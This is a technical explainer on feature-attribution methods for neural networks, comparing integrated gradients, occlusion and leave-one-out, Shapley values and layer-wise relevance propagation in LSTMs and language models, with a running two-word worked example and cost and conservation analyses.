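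Integrated gradients runs a forward and a backward pass at each of m points, so an LSTM takes 2mT steps for a text of T words. With m = 100, a 20-word sentence takes 4,000 steps, compared with 40 for gradient times input and 400 for the methods that run one forward pass per word. Integrated gradients takes fewer steps than those methods only when the text has more than 2m words, or 200 in this case. At 1,000 words, it takes 200,000 steps, compared with a million for the one-pass-per-word methods.

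Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, avoid the averaging by changing the network. If f(kx) = k·f(x), the gradient is the same at every point on the line from zero to x, so gradient times input already equals integrated gradients with a zero baseline. If the output grows with the square of k, as in f = x1 × x2, the scores are twice too large and the user can halve them. Hesse and colleagues trained three ReLU image networks with and without biases. They measured how often the correct class was among the network's top five, and how far gradient times input differed from integrated gradients:

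| Network | Accuracy with biases | Accuracy without biases | Difference with biases | Difference without biases |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AlexNet | 79.21% | 78.54% | 79.0% | 1.2% |
| VGG16 | 90.44% | 90.25% | 97.8% | 0.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 92.56% | 91.12% | 93.8% | 0.0% |

Removing the biases lowered accuracy by at most 1.44 percentage points and made the scores from gradient times input and integrated gradients practically identical. With biases, the scores were very different, so gradient times input is a poor substitute for integrated gradients in an ordinary image network. Removing the biases does not solve the problem for LSTMs, because their gates need the sigmoid.

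### The choice of baseline and path

The user has to choose the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues defend the zero vector as a baseline for text. They argue that training tends to give unimportant words embeddings with small norms, so the zero vector represents a word with no importance. They concede that no actual word has this embedding.

Achara and colleagues instead use real texts as baselines. They study language models that answer medical multiple-choice questions, and explain how much probability a model leaves undecided about its chosen answer. They use other questions as baselines and average the scores over many of them, with 512 sampled points for one model and three sets of 1,024 for another. A baseline must have as many tokens as the input, so they cut or pad it, which can change the model's output for it. The scores may then add up correctly to a difference that the user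 did not mean to explain.

A baseline can also force a score to zero. *LIG* (2026), which applies integrated gradients inside the layers of transformers, considers using a token's own vector as the baseline. Because x_i − x'_i is then zero, the token's contribution to itself is always zero, and the method has to calculate it again with a zero baseline.

Even with a fixed baseline, integrated gradients scores depend on the function's behaviour along the whole line from the baseline to the input. Srinivas and Fleuret construct a function that equals x1 + 3·x2 when both inputs are at most 1 and 3·x1 + x2 when both are above 1. With a zero baseline, integrated gradients gives the scores (2.5, 3.5) at the point (1.5, 1.5), (4, 4) at (2, 2) and (10, 6) at (4, 4). The ranking of the two inputs reverses between the first and last points, although the output is three times as sensitive to x1 as to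 x2 at all three.

Other paths between the same two points also give correct totals. In the two-word example, raising x1 from 0 to 1 and then x2 from 0 to 2 would give the first word 0.381 and the second 0.290. The opposite order would give the first word all 0.671 and the second nothing, because opening a gate has no effect while the memory is empty. Sundararajan and colleagues prefer the straight line because it is the only path that always gives equal scores to two inputs with interchangeable roles and equal values.

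### What all methods of this kind have in common

In their 2025 paper, Taimeskhanov and Garreau prove that a large family of methods shares gradient times input as a core. The family consists of all methods that meet three conditions. The scores add up to f(x) − f(x') for a fixed baseline. An input that never affects the output gets zero. And the method is linear, meaning that the scores for a sum of two functions are the sums of their separate scores. For smooth functions, every such method has the form:

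R_i = (x_i − x'_i) × ∂f/∂x_i + remainder_i

The proof splits f, near the input, into a constant, a linear part and a nonlinear remainder. Because the attribution method is linear, each input's score is the sum of its scores for the three parts. The constant contributes nothing because no input affects it. Each term of the linear part depends on only one input, so that input must receive the term's whole change from the baseline, (x_i − x'_i) × ∂f/∂x_i, and the other inputs receive zero. The score for input i is therefore this product plus its score for the nonlinear remainder. With a zero baseline, the product is gradient times input.

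In the two-word example, the core is (0.370, 0.160) and integrated gradients gives (0.526, 0.145). The remainders are 0.156 and −0.015, which add up to the missing 0.141. Raising x1 before x2 gives remainders of 0.011 and 0.130, which have the same sum. The three conditions determine the sum of the remainders but not how to divide it.

If f is linear, the remainder is zero and all methods in the family agree. If two of them agree on a nearly linear network, that is therefore weak evidence that either is right, because the conditions alone would make them agree. Taimeskhanov and Garreau also suggest that the whole family may share known faults of gradient times input, such as its tendency to trace edges in images.

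The strength of this conclusion depends on the size of the remainder. Taimeskhanov and Garreau bound the remainder by L·d·M/2 for inputs between 0 and 1, where d is the number of inputs, M is the greatest curvature of f, and L limits how much the scores can change when the function's values change slightly. For a 20-word sentence with 60 numbers in each word's embedding, d is 1,200, so the bound is loose unless the network is almost linear.

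Integrated gradients has no such L. The function 0.01 × sin(1000(a − b)) stays between −0.01 and 0.01, yet at a = b = 1 with a zero baseline, integrated gradients produces scores of 10 and −10. The remainder for integrated gradients depends directly on how much the gradient changes between the baseline and the input. In a saturated LSTM that change can be large, so the scores can differ greatly from gradient times input.

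## Occlusion: removing one word at a time

Gradient times input estimates how far the prediction would fall if a word's embedding were zero. Occlusion measures the fall, by setting the embedding to zero and running the network again:

R_t = f(x) − f(x with x_t = 0)

All other words keep their embeddings. A positive score means that the prediction drops without the word, and a negative score means that it rises.

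In the two-word example, setting x1 to zero reduces the prediction to zero, so the first word scores the full 0.671. Setting x2 to zero leaves the gate at 0.5. The prediction is then 0.762 × 0.5 = 0.381, so the second word scores 0.671 − 0.381 = 0.290.

Saturation does not harm occlusion. If x1 rises to 5, both gradient methods give the first word almost no attribution, but occlusion gives it the whole prediction of 0.881. Ancona and colleagues show that an occlusion score equals the input multiplied by the output's average derivative with respect to it, as that input alone moves from zero to its actual value. Integrated gradients also averages derivatives, but it moves all the inputs together.

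The method comes from image recognition, where Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus covered parts of a picture with a grey square and plotted the probability of the correct class against the square's position. *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (2016), by Jiwei Li, Will Monroe and Dan Jurafsky, applied the idea to language. They erased words, phrases, single dimensions of word embeddings and hidden units. They also looked for cases where erasing something improved the network's decision, which suggested that the network was wrong to rely on it.

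### Choosing what to measure and how to remove a word

Arras and colleagues distinguish two versions of the score, the difference in the raw class score and the difference in the probability. These can give very different results. Suppose there are two classes, the non-target class has a raw score of 0, and removing a word lowers the target's raw score by 2. If the target's score falls from 2 to 0, its probability falls from 0.881 to 0.5, a difference of 0.381. If the score falls from 6 to 4, the probability falls by only 0.016. A word in a confidently classified sentence can therefore look unimportant just because the softmax has saturated.

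With language models, people usually call the method "leave-one-out" and apply it to a response the model has already written. *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) defines the score of a passage in the prompt as the log-probability of the response given the full prompt, minus its log-probability without that passage. A score of 2.3 means the response is about ten times as likely with the passage as without it.

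The score also depends on how removal is defined, and zeroing and deletion can give different scores that are each correct for their own definition. Zeroing keeps the word's place in the sequence, while deletion makes the text one word shorter. An LSTM treats the two differently because it carries out a full cell step for a zero vector, and the forget gate scales the memory in that step. When the second word of the two-word example is deleted, no gate acts on the memory and the prediction is 0.762. The second word's score is then 0.671 − 0.762 = −0.091, compared with +0.290 under zeroing. The signs differ because the second word's forget gate lets through more of the memory than a zero vector's gate would, but less than if there were no gate.

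Arras and colleagues chose zeroing because deletion had done worse in an earlier experiment on grammatical agreement. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) points out that deletion can also produce ungrammatical text, such as "This movie great". A user can instead substitute a neutral token, average over replacement words drawn from some distribution, or, in a transformer, stop the other tokens from attending to the removed one. *Jevidence* (2026) notes that blocking attention doesn't work for the Qwen models because some of their layers use linear attention, which has no attention weights to block, so the removed token would still influence the output.

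Occlusion scores also depend on the size of the removed unit. Ancona and colleagues covered an image with grey squares of different sizes, and the scores highlighted the main subject only when the squares were larger. For text, a word's occlusion score generally differs from the sum of the scores of its embedding numbers. If f is the product of a word's two embedding numbers and both equal 1, zeroing either number reduces f from 1 to 0, so each number scores 1. Zeroing the whole word also reduces f from 1 to 0, so the word scores 1, while the scores of its two numbers sum to 2.

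### T + 1 forward passes and nothing else

Occlusion requires one forward pass on the unaltered text and one more for each word removed. It needs no backward pass and no access to the network's weights or derivatives, so it is the only method in the 2019 comparison available to someone who can only send texts to a company's model and receive scores back.

Running the passes in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't lower the bill if the provider charges by the token. For a 1,000-token text, the full text and its 1,000 shortened versions contain 1,000,000 tokens in total.

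### Why nothing fixes the sum

The 2019 overview leaves the total of the occlusion scores blank. It is possible to fill in the entry by splitting the prediction into parts that belong to single words and parts that belong to groups. The two-word example has four cases:

| Words present | Prediction |
|---|---:|
| Neither | 0 |
| First only | 0.381 |
| Second only | 0 |
| Both | 0.671 |

On its own, the first word contributes 0.381 and the second contributes nothing. The remaining 0.290 of the prediction is an interaction, which appears only when both words are present. Removing the first word eliminates its own contribution and the interaction, so its score is 0.671. Removing the second eliminates only the interaction, so its score is 0.290. The scores add up to 0.961, which exceeds the prediction by 0.290 because occlusion counts the interaction twice.

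The same reasoning works for any number of words. The interaction of a group is whatever the prediction contains when only that group is present, beyond the parts that belong to smaller groups. Removing any member destroys it, so an interaction among k words enters the sum k times:

sum of scores = f(x) − f(baseline) + sum over all groups of (k − 1) × (interaction of the group)

If the function is additive, all the interactions are zero and the occlusion scores add up to the prediction. This is why occlusion conserved the prediction when Arras and colleagues trained LSTMs to add two numbers. At the other extreme, if a prediction of 1 requires all 20 words of a sentence, each word scores 1 and the sum is 20.

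*TracLLM* (2025), which traces a language model's answers back to texts in a long prompt, gives an example of an interaction. One text compares Alice with Bob, another compares Bob with Charlie, and the model answers "Alice is taller than Charlie". The answer depends on both texts, so each gets full credit for it.

Redundancy causes the opposite error. If two sentences both state the fact that an answer depends on, removing either one changes nothing, so both score zero. Each sentence would contribute 1 alone, and the two together also contribute 1, so their interaction is −1. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an extreme case in which every agent in a team of language models has a clone. Removing any one agent doesn't affect the result, so leave-one-out gives every agent zero credit. Rescaling the scores can't fix this,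 because their total stays zero whatever the factor.

### Right for one word, or right for all of them

Ancona and colleagues compare methods using a property called *sensitivity-n*. A method satisfies it if, for every set of n inputs, their scores add up to the change in the prediction from removing all n at once. Occlusion satisfies sensitivity-1 by definition. A method that conserves f(x) − f(baseline) satisfies sensitivity-T, where T is the number of words in the input.

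The two-word example shows why a method can't generally satisfy both sensitivity-1 and sensitivity-2. Sensitivity-1 requires scores of 0.671 and 0.290, which add up to 0.961, but sensitivity-2 requires a total of 0.671. A method that gives each word one score can't record an interaction separately, so it has to count the interaction more than once, split it or ignore it. Ancona and colleagues prove that the methods they compare, which include gradient times input, integrated gradients and occlusion, all satisfy sensitivity-n for every n only if the model behaves linearly. In that case, the methods all give the same scores.

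They also measured how closely the methods' scores match actual changes in the output. For each n, they removed 100 random sets of n inputs from an image or a text and calculated the correlation between the sum of the scores in each set and the resulting change in the output. They averaged the results over about a thousand examples per dataset. In every experiment, occlusion's correlation was perfect at n = 1 and fell steadily as n grew. With a very shallow network for film reviews, all the methods agreed and the correlation was close to its maximum for almost all set sizes, so that network was nearly additive.

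Ancona and colleagues compared occlusion with integrated gradients on a handwritten digit by removing pixels one after another, starting with the ones each method scored highest. The output changed faster at first with the occlusion scores, but after about 20 pixels it had changed more with integrated gradients. Occlusion had found the pixels that mattered most individually but missed groups of pixels that could substitute for one another.

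### Shapley values restore the total

Shapley values, which come from cooperative game theory, also use removal, but unlike occlusion they conserve the prediction. Computing them involves adding words one at a time to an empty text, in some order, and recording how much each word changes the prediction. A word's Shapley value is the average change it causes over all possible orders, as *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) explains.

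The two-word example has only two orders. As with the paths that raise x1 and x2 one after the other, the words get 0.381 and 0.290 if the first word comes first, and 0.671 and 0 if the second does. The averages are:

- first word: (0.381 + 0.671) / 2 = 0.526
- second word: (0.290 + 0) / 2 = 0.145

These add up to 0.671. Conservation holds for any function because, in every order, the predictions start at f(baseline) and end at f(x), so the changes add up to f(x) − f(baseline). Averaging over orders keeps that sum. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) states the result as all the values plus the prediction for the empty input adding up to f(x).

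An equivalent description is that the Shapley value divides each interaction equally among the words in it, where occlusion gives the whole interaction to every one of them:

| Function (1 = word present, 0 = absent) | Prediction with both words | Occlusion scores | Shapley values |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Additive: 2a + b | 3 | 2 and 1 | 2 and 1 |
| Both words needed: a × b | 1 | 1 and 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
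| Either word enough: max(a, b) | 1 | 0 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| The two-word example | 0.671 | 0.671 and 0.290 | 0.526 and 0.145 |

Integrated gradients gave the same 0.526 and 0.145, but only because of the inputs chosen. At x1 = 1 and x2 = 2, the two words have interchangeable roles in the interaction, so both methods split it equally between the words. At x2 = 4, the Shapley values are 0.564 and 0.184, while integrated gradients gives 0.610 and 0.138.

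The usual argument for Shapley values is that no other scores meet three conditions. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), by Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee, calls them local accuracy (the scores add up to the right total), missingness (an absent input gets zero) and consistency. Consistency means that if a model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before, whatever other inputs are present, its score must not fall. Occlusion meets the second and third conditions but not the first. It is consistent because a word's score is its contribution when all the other words are present, so the score can't fall unless that contribution does.

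Calculating that total exactly requires the prediction for each of the 2^T possible subsets of a text with T words, because the change from adding a word depends on which words are already there but not on their order. A 20-word text takes 1,048,576 forward passes, compared with 21 for occlusion, and a 40-word text takes more than a trillion.

*TracLLM* describes the common workaround of sampling random orders. Each order takes about T forward passes, so 100 orders for a 20-word sentence take about 2,000. The changes in each order add up to f(x) − f(baseline), so the sampled values have exactly the right total even after one order, and only the division between the words is uncertain. Users therefore can't tell from the sum whether they have sampled enough orders, whereas in integrated gradients a wrong sum shows that they have used too few points.

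*Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) tested leave-one-out and Shapley values as ways to decide which parts of a prompt to drop. Leave-one-out was reasonable when computation was limited, but Shapley values were better when accuracy mattered more.

### Cheaper leave-one-out for language models

Even T + 1 passes are too many for a large language model with a long prompt. Liu and colleagues combined several shortcuts and tested them mainly on Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, using three sets of questions about supplied documents. The prompts averaged between 1,249 and 4,116 tokens and were divided into about 40 to 50 sentences or paragraphs.

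Reusing earlier work costs no accuracy in principle. In a model that reads from left to right, a token's keys and values depend only on the tokens before it. After removing the tenth sentence, the program can take the stored keys and values for the first nine and start computing from there. Averaged over all the sentences, this halves the computation. The measured speed-up was about 1.6, and the scores changed only through rounding. (An LSTM allows the same saving: if the program stores the state after each word, 20 words take 210 cell steps instead of 400.)

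A second shortcut scores whole paragraphs first, by removing them one at a time. The program then applies leave-one-out to the sentences in a shortened prompt that contains only the highest-scoring paragraphs. For a text of 40 sentences in ten equal paragraphs, of which the program keeps two, Liu and colleagues' formula shows the computation falling from the equivalent of 39 passes over the full text to 10.4.

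Grouping relies on the paragraph's score being close to the sum of its sentences' scores. On the HotpotQA questions, the correlation between the two was 0.97. This suggests that sentences within a paragraph interacted little, although two quantities can be highly correlated without being equal. Grouping can still fail if two paragraphs contain the same decisive fact, because both can score close to zero and drop out in the first round.

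The third shortcut replaces the large model with a small one from the same family, which calculates how probable the large model's answer is with and without each sentence. Scores from an 8-billion-parameter model had a correlation of 0.94 with those from the 70-billion-parameter model, and scores from a 1-billion-parameter model had a correlation of 0.88. Computation falls roughly in proportion to model size, so the smallest model needs about a seventieth as much. Small models from other families also worked, but somewhat less well.

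Together, the shortcuts made leave-one-out more than 300 times faster, so that it took about a thirtieth of the time needed to generate the response. At a 300-fold speed-up, agreement with the sentences that people had marked as important in HotpotQA, measured by how high those sentences ranked, fell by only 10%. Most of these tests concern finding the few passages with unusually high scores, so they provide less evidence about the accuracy of the many small scores, which also matter when adding up all the scores.

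*Jevidence* trains a predictor to reproduce leave-one-out scores from the model's attention weights, so only the predictor's training examples require rerunning the model once for each removed word.

### An estimate whose cost does not grow with the text

All these shortcuts rest on measurements with particular models. Liaw and colleagues instead prove a bound. Their algorithm estimates the effect of deleting each of n tokens, with an error of at most ε times a constant and a probability of 99%, using a number of evaluations proportional to

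√(log(1/ε)) / ε

or n if that is smaller. The length of the prompt doesn't appear in the first expression, so at a fixed accuracy a prompt of a million tokens needs no more evaluations than one of half a million, once both are long enough for the bound to apply.

The algorithm gives each token a number w between 0 (fully present) and 1 (deleted). As a token's w increases, the other tokens attend to it proportionally less. The output is then a smooth function of all the w's, and a Taylor series around the full prompt approximates the effect of raising one of them to 1. A backward pass gives the first-order term, which is the linear estimate, for every token at once. The higher-order terms correct this estimate.

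Those terms are the difficulty. For 1,000 tokens, the second-order coefficients form a table A with a million entries, of which the algorithm needs only the 1,000 on the diagonal. It draws a random number g_j for each token and computes the product of the table and these numbers, which takes only a small multiple of the work of one model run and doesn't require the table itself. Entry i of the product is

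A_ii × g_i + sum of A_ij × g_j over all other tokens j

The g's are complex numbers with random directions. Multiplying the entry by the complex conjugate of g_i turns the first part into A_ii on average, while the other parts average to zero. The algorithm repeats this with new random numbers, discards the most extreme results and averages the rest. Higher orders work similarly. For the tokens whose estimates appear noisiest, the algorithm deletes the token and reruns the model.

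The guarantee requires *stability*, a condition that Sam Gunn introduced earlier in 2026 for a related problem about training data. Interactions among many tokens at once must be weak in total. Specifically, the combined size of all the coefficients of order r must shrink quickly as r grows, and the limit on that size must not increase with the length of the prompt. Nobody has proved that language models meet this condition.

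Liaw and colleagues also prove that no algorithm of this type can do better by more than a constant factor. They consider functions for which the deletion effects are the diagonal of an unknown random table. Each evaluation reveals only a few products of the table with chosen vectors, so with too few evaluations, some diagonal entry remains too uncertain. The proof covers algorithms that use only the model's outputs and derivatives. An algorithm that also used the network's internal structure might need fewer evaluations.

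With the constants used in the proof, an error of 1/64 at 99% certainty takes about 74,000 evaluations, so the method is guaranteed to need fewer evaluations only for prompts with more tokens than that. Most of these evaluations also take more computation than an ordinary forward pass. The constants in such proofs are usually chosen for convenience, and far fewer evaluations may be enough in practice.

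In their only experiment, Liaw and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-1B twelve short texts, one of which said that a ceramic coating turns blue when heated, and asked about the colour. Deleting that text lowered the probability of the answer more than deleting any other. They calculated its effect exactly and estimated the other eleven effects in 128 trials of eight random draws each. The estimated size of the coefficients fell over the four orders they examined, as stability requires, and the estimates varied less than those of a simpler algorithm based on Gunn's. They describe the experiment as a proof of concept and acknowledge that twelve direct deletions might have been faster. Four orders on a single short prompt can't show whether the stability condition holds for the long prompts where the method would save time.

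### Texts unlike the training data

Occlusion is often criticized for testing the network on inputs outside its training distribution. Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020) argue in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* that zeroing a word creates such an input, so the resulting scores are misleading. The prediction may fall because the input is unusual, even if the word mattered little.

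Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, reject this version of the argument but defend a stronger one. They point out that, for a given trained network, replacing the word clearly caused the prediction to fall. But people expect a score to reflect what the network learned from its data. Hase, Xie and Bansal imagine a model that learns the sentiment of single words and then receives a neutral mask token instead of a word. Every score depends on the model's output for the mask token, which never occurred in training, so that output depends largely on the random starting weights and other design choices.

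The two-word example has the same weakness. The second word's score of 0.290 depends on the gate being half open for a zero vector. If no zero vector occurred in training, that gate value was never checked against data.

One remedy is to remove words in a less disruptive way. Hase and colleagues removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random from the inputs of two transformer classifiers, BERT and RoBERTa, and compared the loss of accuracy. Accuracy fell least when they blocked attention to the removed tokens or substituted the mask token. In one comparison, zero vectors reduced accuracy by up to 10.45 percentage points more than the mask token did. This counts against the definition that Arras and colleagues use, although they applied it to LSTMs.

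Training on incomplete texts works better. Hase and colleagues added a second copy of every training example with most of its tokens removed. Accuracy on complete texts fell by 0.7 points on average over six datasets, while accuracy on incomplete texts rose by up to 22.9 points, and the form of removal made almost no difference. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) similarly uses a model that supports masking, so that leave-one-out inputs resemble its training data. However, the developer has to train for this in advance, so neither approach can be used to explain a network that is already in use.

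Kim and colleagues propose a remedy that doesn't change the network. They use BERT to suggest words for the gap, then average the network's predictions over the suggestions in proportion to their probability. Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021), in *Double Trouble*, found no evidence that this improves on plain deletion. They also showed that when BERT can easily predict the removed word, its score is close to zero no matter how much the classifier relies on it. In "hot air balloons", BERT predicts "hot" from the other words with a probability of 0.9997, so the average is almost identical to the prediction for the original text. The score stayed close to zero when they randomised the weights of the classifier's last layer.

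Their other reply is that removing one word isn't very disruptive. On three datasets, deleting a single token lowered the accuracy of BERT classifiers by 1.1 to 4.9 points, while deleting about half the tokens lowered it by 16.4 to 25.7. Single deletions are therefore unlikely to cause gross errors, but they could still cause smaller ones. An occlusion score is the shift in the prediction when a word is removed, and that shift can happen for the wrong reason without changing the chosen class.

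The objection applies more strongly to Shapley values. Each order starts from an empty text, so about half of the texts in it lack at least half of their words. Conserving the total by removal therefore requires many predictions on the kind of input the network handles worst. Realistic replacements may be more useful there. Pham and colleagues also tested LIME, which fits a linear model to the predictions for many versions of a text with about half the words missing. Filling the gaps with BERT's suggestions improved LIME slightly but consistently in tests that retrained the classifier without the top-scoring words. It did not make the scores agree better with the words that people had marked as important.

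## Layer-wise relevance propagation in recurrent networks

Shapley values add up to the right total, but computing them requires rerunning the network on many incomplete texts. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) comes close to that total with a single backward pass on the complete text. The pass starts with the prediction f(x) at the output and divides it among the units of the layer below. Each of those units divides its share, called its relevance, among the units below it, and so on down to the words.

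Hao (2020), in *Attribution Analysis of Grammatical Dependencies in LSTMs*, explains how LRP divides relevance with the example of a person whose two part-time jobs pay €600 and €400 before tax, and who has €800 left after tax. Tax is not a linear function of income, but it seems natural to divide the €800 in proportion to gross pay, which gives €480 and €320. LRP does the same at every unit, with the weighted inputs as gross pay and the activation function as the tax.

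### Why conservation at each unit is enough

Write R_(i←k) for the amount that unit k passes down to unit i. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* defines the method by two conditions:

- The amounts a unit passes down add up to its relevance: R_k = sum of R_(i←k) over all i.
- A unit's relevance is the sum of the amounts it gets from above: R_i = sum of R_(i←k) over all k.

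The two conditions imply that neighbouring layers have the same total relevance. By the first condition, the sum of all R_k in the upper layer equals the sum of all the amounts passed down. Grouping those amounts by the receiving unit doesn't change their sum, which by the second condition equals the sum of all R_i in the lower layer. The top layer's total is f(x), so the input's total is also f(x).

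The proof applies to any network without loops, including an LSTM unrolled in time into one copy of the cell for each word.

The two conditions don't determine how a unit should divide its relevance. The original paper gives an example of a bad rule that satisfies both. For a linear classifier, the rule divides f(x) among the inputs in proportion to the absolute size of each input's term. The relevances add up to f(x), but they all have the same sign as the prediction, even for inputs that count against it.

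### The epsilon rule and its two leaks

The usual rule for text keeps the signs. A linear layer computes z_j = a_1·w_1j + a_2·w_2j + ... + b_j, where the a's are the values of the units below, the w's are weights and b_j is a bias. The epsilon rule passes down

R_(i←j) = a_i·w_ij / (z_j + ε·sign(z_j)) × R_j

The *stabiliser* ε is a small positive number that keeps the denominator away from zero. An activation function such as tanh passes its relevance on unchanged.

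In this example, a layer has two inputs and two upper units, A and B, with relevances of 4 and 2. The stabiliser is zero.

| | Term in A | Term in B | Passed down by A | Passed down by B | Relevance |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Input 1 | 3 | 1 | 6 | 0.5 | 6.5 |
| Input 2 | −1 | 2 | −2 | 1 | −1 |
| Bias | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Sum | 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 6 |

The bias causes the first leak. It has no units below it to receive its 0.5, so the two inputs get only 5.5 of the 6. A bias can also make the inputs' total larger than the unit's relevance. If the unit's relevance is 2, the inputs' terms add up to 3 and the bias is −1, then the inputs get 3 and the bias gets −1.

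The stabiliser causes the second leak. With ε = 1, far larger than anyone would normally use, A would divide by 3 instead of 2 and pass down 2.67 of its 4. For a positive z_j, the inputs together get

R_j × (1 − (b_j + ε) / (z_j + ε))

A user could set ε to zero, as Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues did in their arithmetic test, but the scores become very large when a unit's terms nearly cancel. If the terms are 5 and −4.99 and the relevance is 1, the inputs get 500 and −499. These scores add up to 1, as they should, but they are useless as an explanation because they are so large and opposite in sign. With ε = 0.1 they shrink to 45.5 and −45.4, but the stabiliser absorbs 91% of the relevance.

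The relevance lost to the stabiliser and the biases can be recovered. In their 2017 paper on sentiment, Arras and colleagues used ε = 0.001 and divided the stabiliser's share equally among the unit's inputs. By default they left the biases' share with the biases, but an optional setting divides it equally too, which makes the total exact. However, an equal division is unrelated to what the inputs contributed. Hao instead reports the biases' relevance separately, so that f(x) equals the sum of the word scores plus the sum of the bias scores. This is more informative because it shows how much of the prediction is not attributed to any word.

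### Four ways to divide a product

The epsilon rule divides relevance among the terms of a sum, so it does not apply to the factors of a product. When tanh(x1) × sigmoid(x2) equals 0.671, setting either factor to zero removes the whole output. Using ordinary derivatives, as gradient times input does, assigns the full 0.671 to each factor, which doubles the total relevance. Arras and colleagues dismiss Ancona and colleagues' LSTM results for LRP because that test used ordinary derivatives at the products.

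A conserving rule has to divide the product's relevance R between the gate and the signal. Researchers have tried four divisions, in which g and s are the values of the gate and the signal after their activation functions:

| Rule | Signal gets | Gate gets | Score of word 1 | Score of word 2 |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| All to the signal | R | 0 | 0.671 | 0 |
| Proportional | R × s / (g + s) | R × g / (g + s) | 0.311 | 0.360 |
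| Proportional in absolute value | R × abs(s) / (abs(g) + abs(s)) | R × abs(g) / (abs(g) + abs(s)) | 0.311 | 0.360 |
| Half each | R / 2 | R / 2 | 0.335 | 0.335 |

The last two columns show the rules applied to the two-word example, where s = 0.762 and g = 0.881. All four rules conserve the 0.671 and need a single backward pass, so neither property in the 2019 overview helps to choose between them.

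The two proportional rules agree here only because both factors are positive. If x1 is −1, the signal is −0.762 and the prediction is −0.671. The sum g + s is only 0.119, so the proportional rule gives the first word +4.29 and the second −4.96. The first word makes the prediction negative, yet it gets a large positive score. The absolute-value rule gives the two words −0.311 and −0.360. Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues found that the proportional rule needed a stabiliser of 0.2 for numerical stability on their sentiment network, compared with 0.001 for the other rules. In the example above, a stabiliser of 0.2 would absorb 63% of the relevance.

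Any rule that gives relevance to the gate has a further problem, because a sigmoid outputs 0.5 when its input is zero, which leaves the gate half open. At x1 = 1 and x2 = 0.001, the half-each rule gives the second word 0.190, although replacing that word with zero would lower the prediction by only 0.0002. The gate would still be half open without the word, but the epsilon rule gives the gate's relevance to the word because the gate has no other input. Ancona and colleagues suspect a similar cause for the meaningless scores that the epsilon rule produced in image networks with sigmoid activations.

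Giving all the relevance to the signal avoids this. Arras and colleagues, who proposed the rule, argue that it takes the gate into account indirectly, because the gate has already determined how large the product is. Suppose two signals of 0.8 enter a memory through gates of 0.9 and 0.1. They add 0.72 and 0.08 to the memory, so the epsilon rule gives them 90% and 10% of its relevance. But the gate itself receives no relevance, so the word that set it gets no credit for doing so.

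Sometimes the input that controls a gate matters most. Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues trained an LSTM to predict the reward in a simple game in which coins count only after the player has picked up a moneybag. The network stored that the player had the moneybag and used this to open the input gate for coins. When all relevance went to the signal and none to the gate, picking up the moneybag received no relevance. The rules that split relevance between gate and signal, either proportionally or equally, did detect it, although a small part of the relevance remained in the cell.

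In an ordinary LSTM, words supply content as well as setting gates, so the signal-takes-all rule, which assigns no relevance to gates, omits only part of their effect. Arras and colleagues applied the rule to 213 phrases such as "not good" that the sentiment network classified as negative. Relevance to the negative class averaged 2.5 for the negation and −1.4 for the positive word. The negation's relevance must therefore have come through the content it supplied.

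None of the four rules captures the effect of a word that closes a gate. At x2 = −4, the prediction is 0.014, but replacing the second word with a zero vector would raise it to 0.381, so occlusion gives the word −0.367. The four rules give it 0, 0.0003, 0.0003 and 0.007. They divide a small positive product between two positive factors, so their scores can't reflect how much larger the product would have been without the second word.

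### One step backwards through an LSTM

With the signal-takes-all rule, the backward pass at word t is short. Leaving out the stabiliser, it computes:

```
R(c_t)  = R(h_t) + (amount from word t+1)
R(g_t)  = R(c_t) ⊙ (i_t ⊙ g_t) / c_t
amount for word t−1 = R(c_t) ⊙ (f_t ⊙ c_(t-1)) / c_t
```

The first line assigns all the relevance of the output h_t to the memory and none to the output gate. The next two lines divide the memory's relevance between new and old content. The epsilon rule then divides R(g_t) among the terms of W_g h_(t-1) + U_g x_t + b_g. The part assigned to x_t, summed over the embedding dimensions, is the word's score, and the part assigned to h_(t-1) passes back to the previous word. Only b_g and the output bias can absorb relevance, because the gates' biases receive none.

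Relevance propagation can start from the difference between two output scores instead of a single class score. Hao did this to study whether a language model that has read "The keys on the table" prefers "are" to "is". Because relevance scores add up, Hao could also treat several words as one unit. "The" has the same form before singular and plural nouns, but it often scored about as high as the noun, and its score tended to offset the noun's (the correlation was −0.73). The noun's score alone would therefore misrepresent the whole phrase's contribution.

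### The deep Taylor argument

Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for the signal-takes-all rule, using a framework from *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2015). The framework treats a unit's relevance as a function of the unit's inputs. The user picks a *root point*, where the function is zero, and approximates the function from there with a first-order Taylor expansion. For an image, a good root point is the image with the object removed. The expansion has one term per input, which is that input's share of the relevance.

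For a gate and a signal, let z_g and z_s be their values before the activation functions. The argument assumes that the product's relevance is

R = sigmoid(z_g) × tanh(z_s) × c

where c is a constant. A sigmoid is never zero, so R can be zero only if z_s = 0, and the nearest root point is (z_g, 0). The two terms of the expansion are:

- gate: slope of the sigmoid at z_g × tanh(0) × c × (z_g − z_g) = 0
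- signal: sigmoid(z_g) × slope of tanh at 0 × c × z_s = sigmoid(z_g) × c × z_s

So the gate gets nothing. Choosing a different root point wouldn't change this, since tanh(0) appears in the gate's term at every root.

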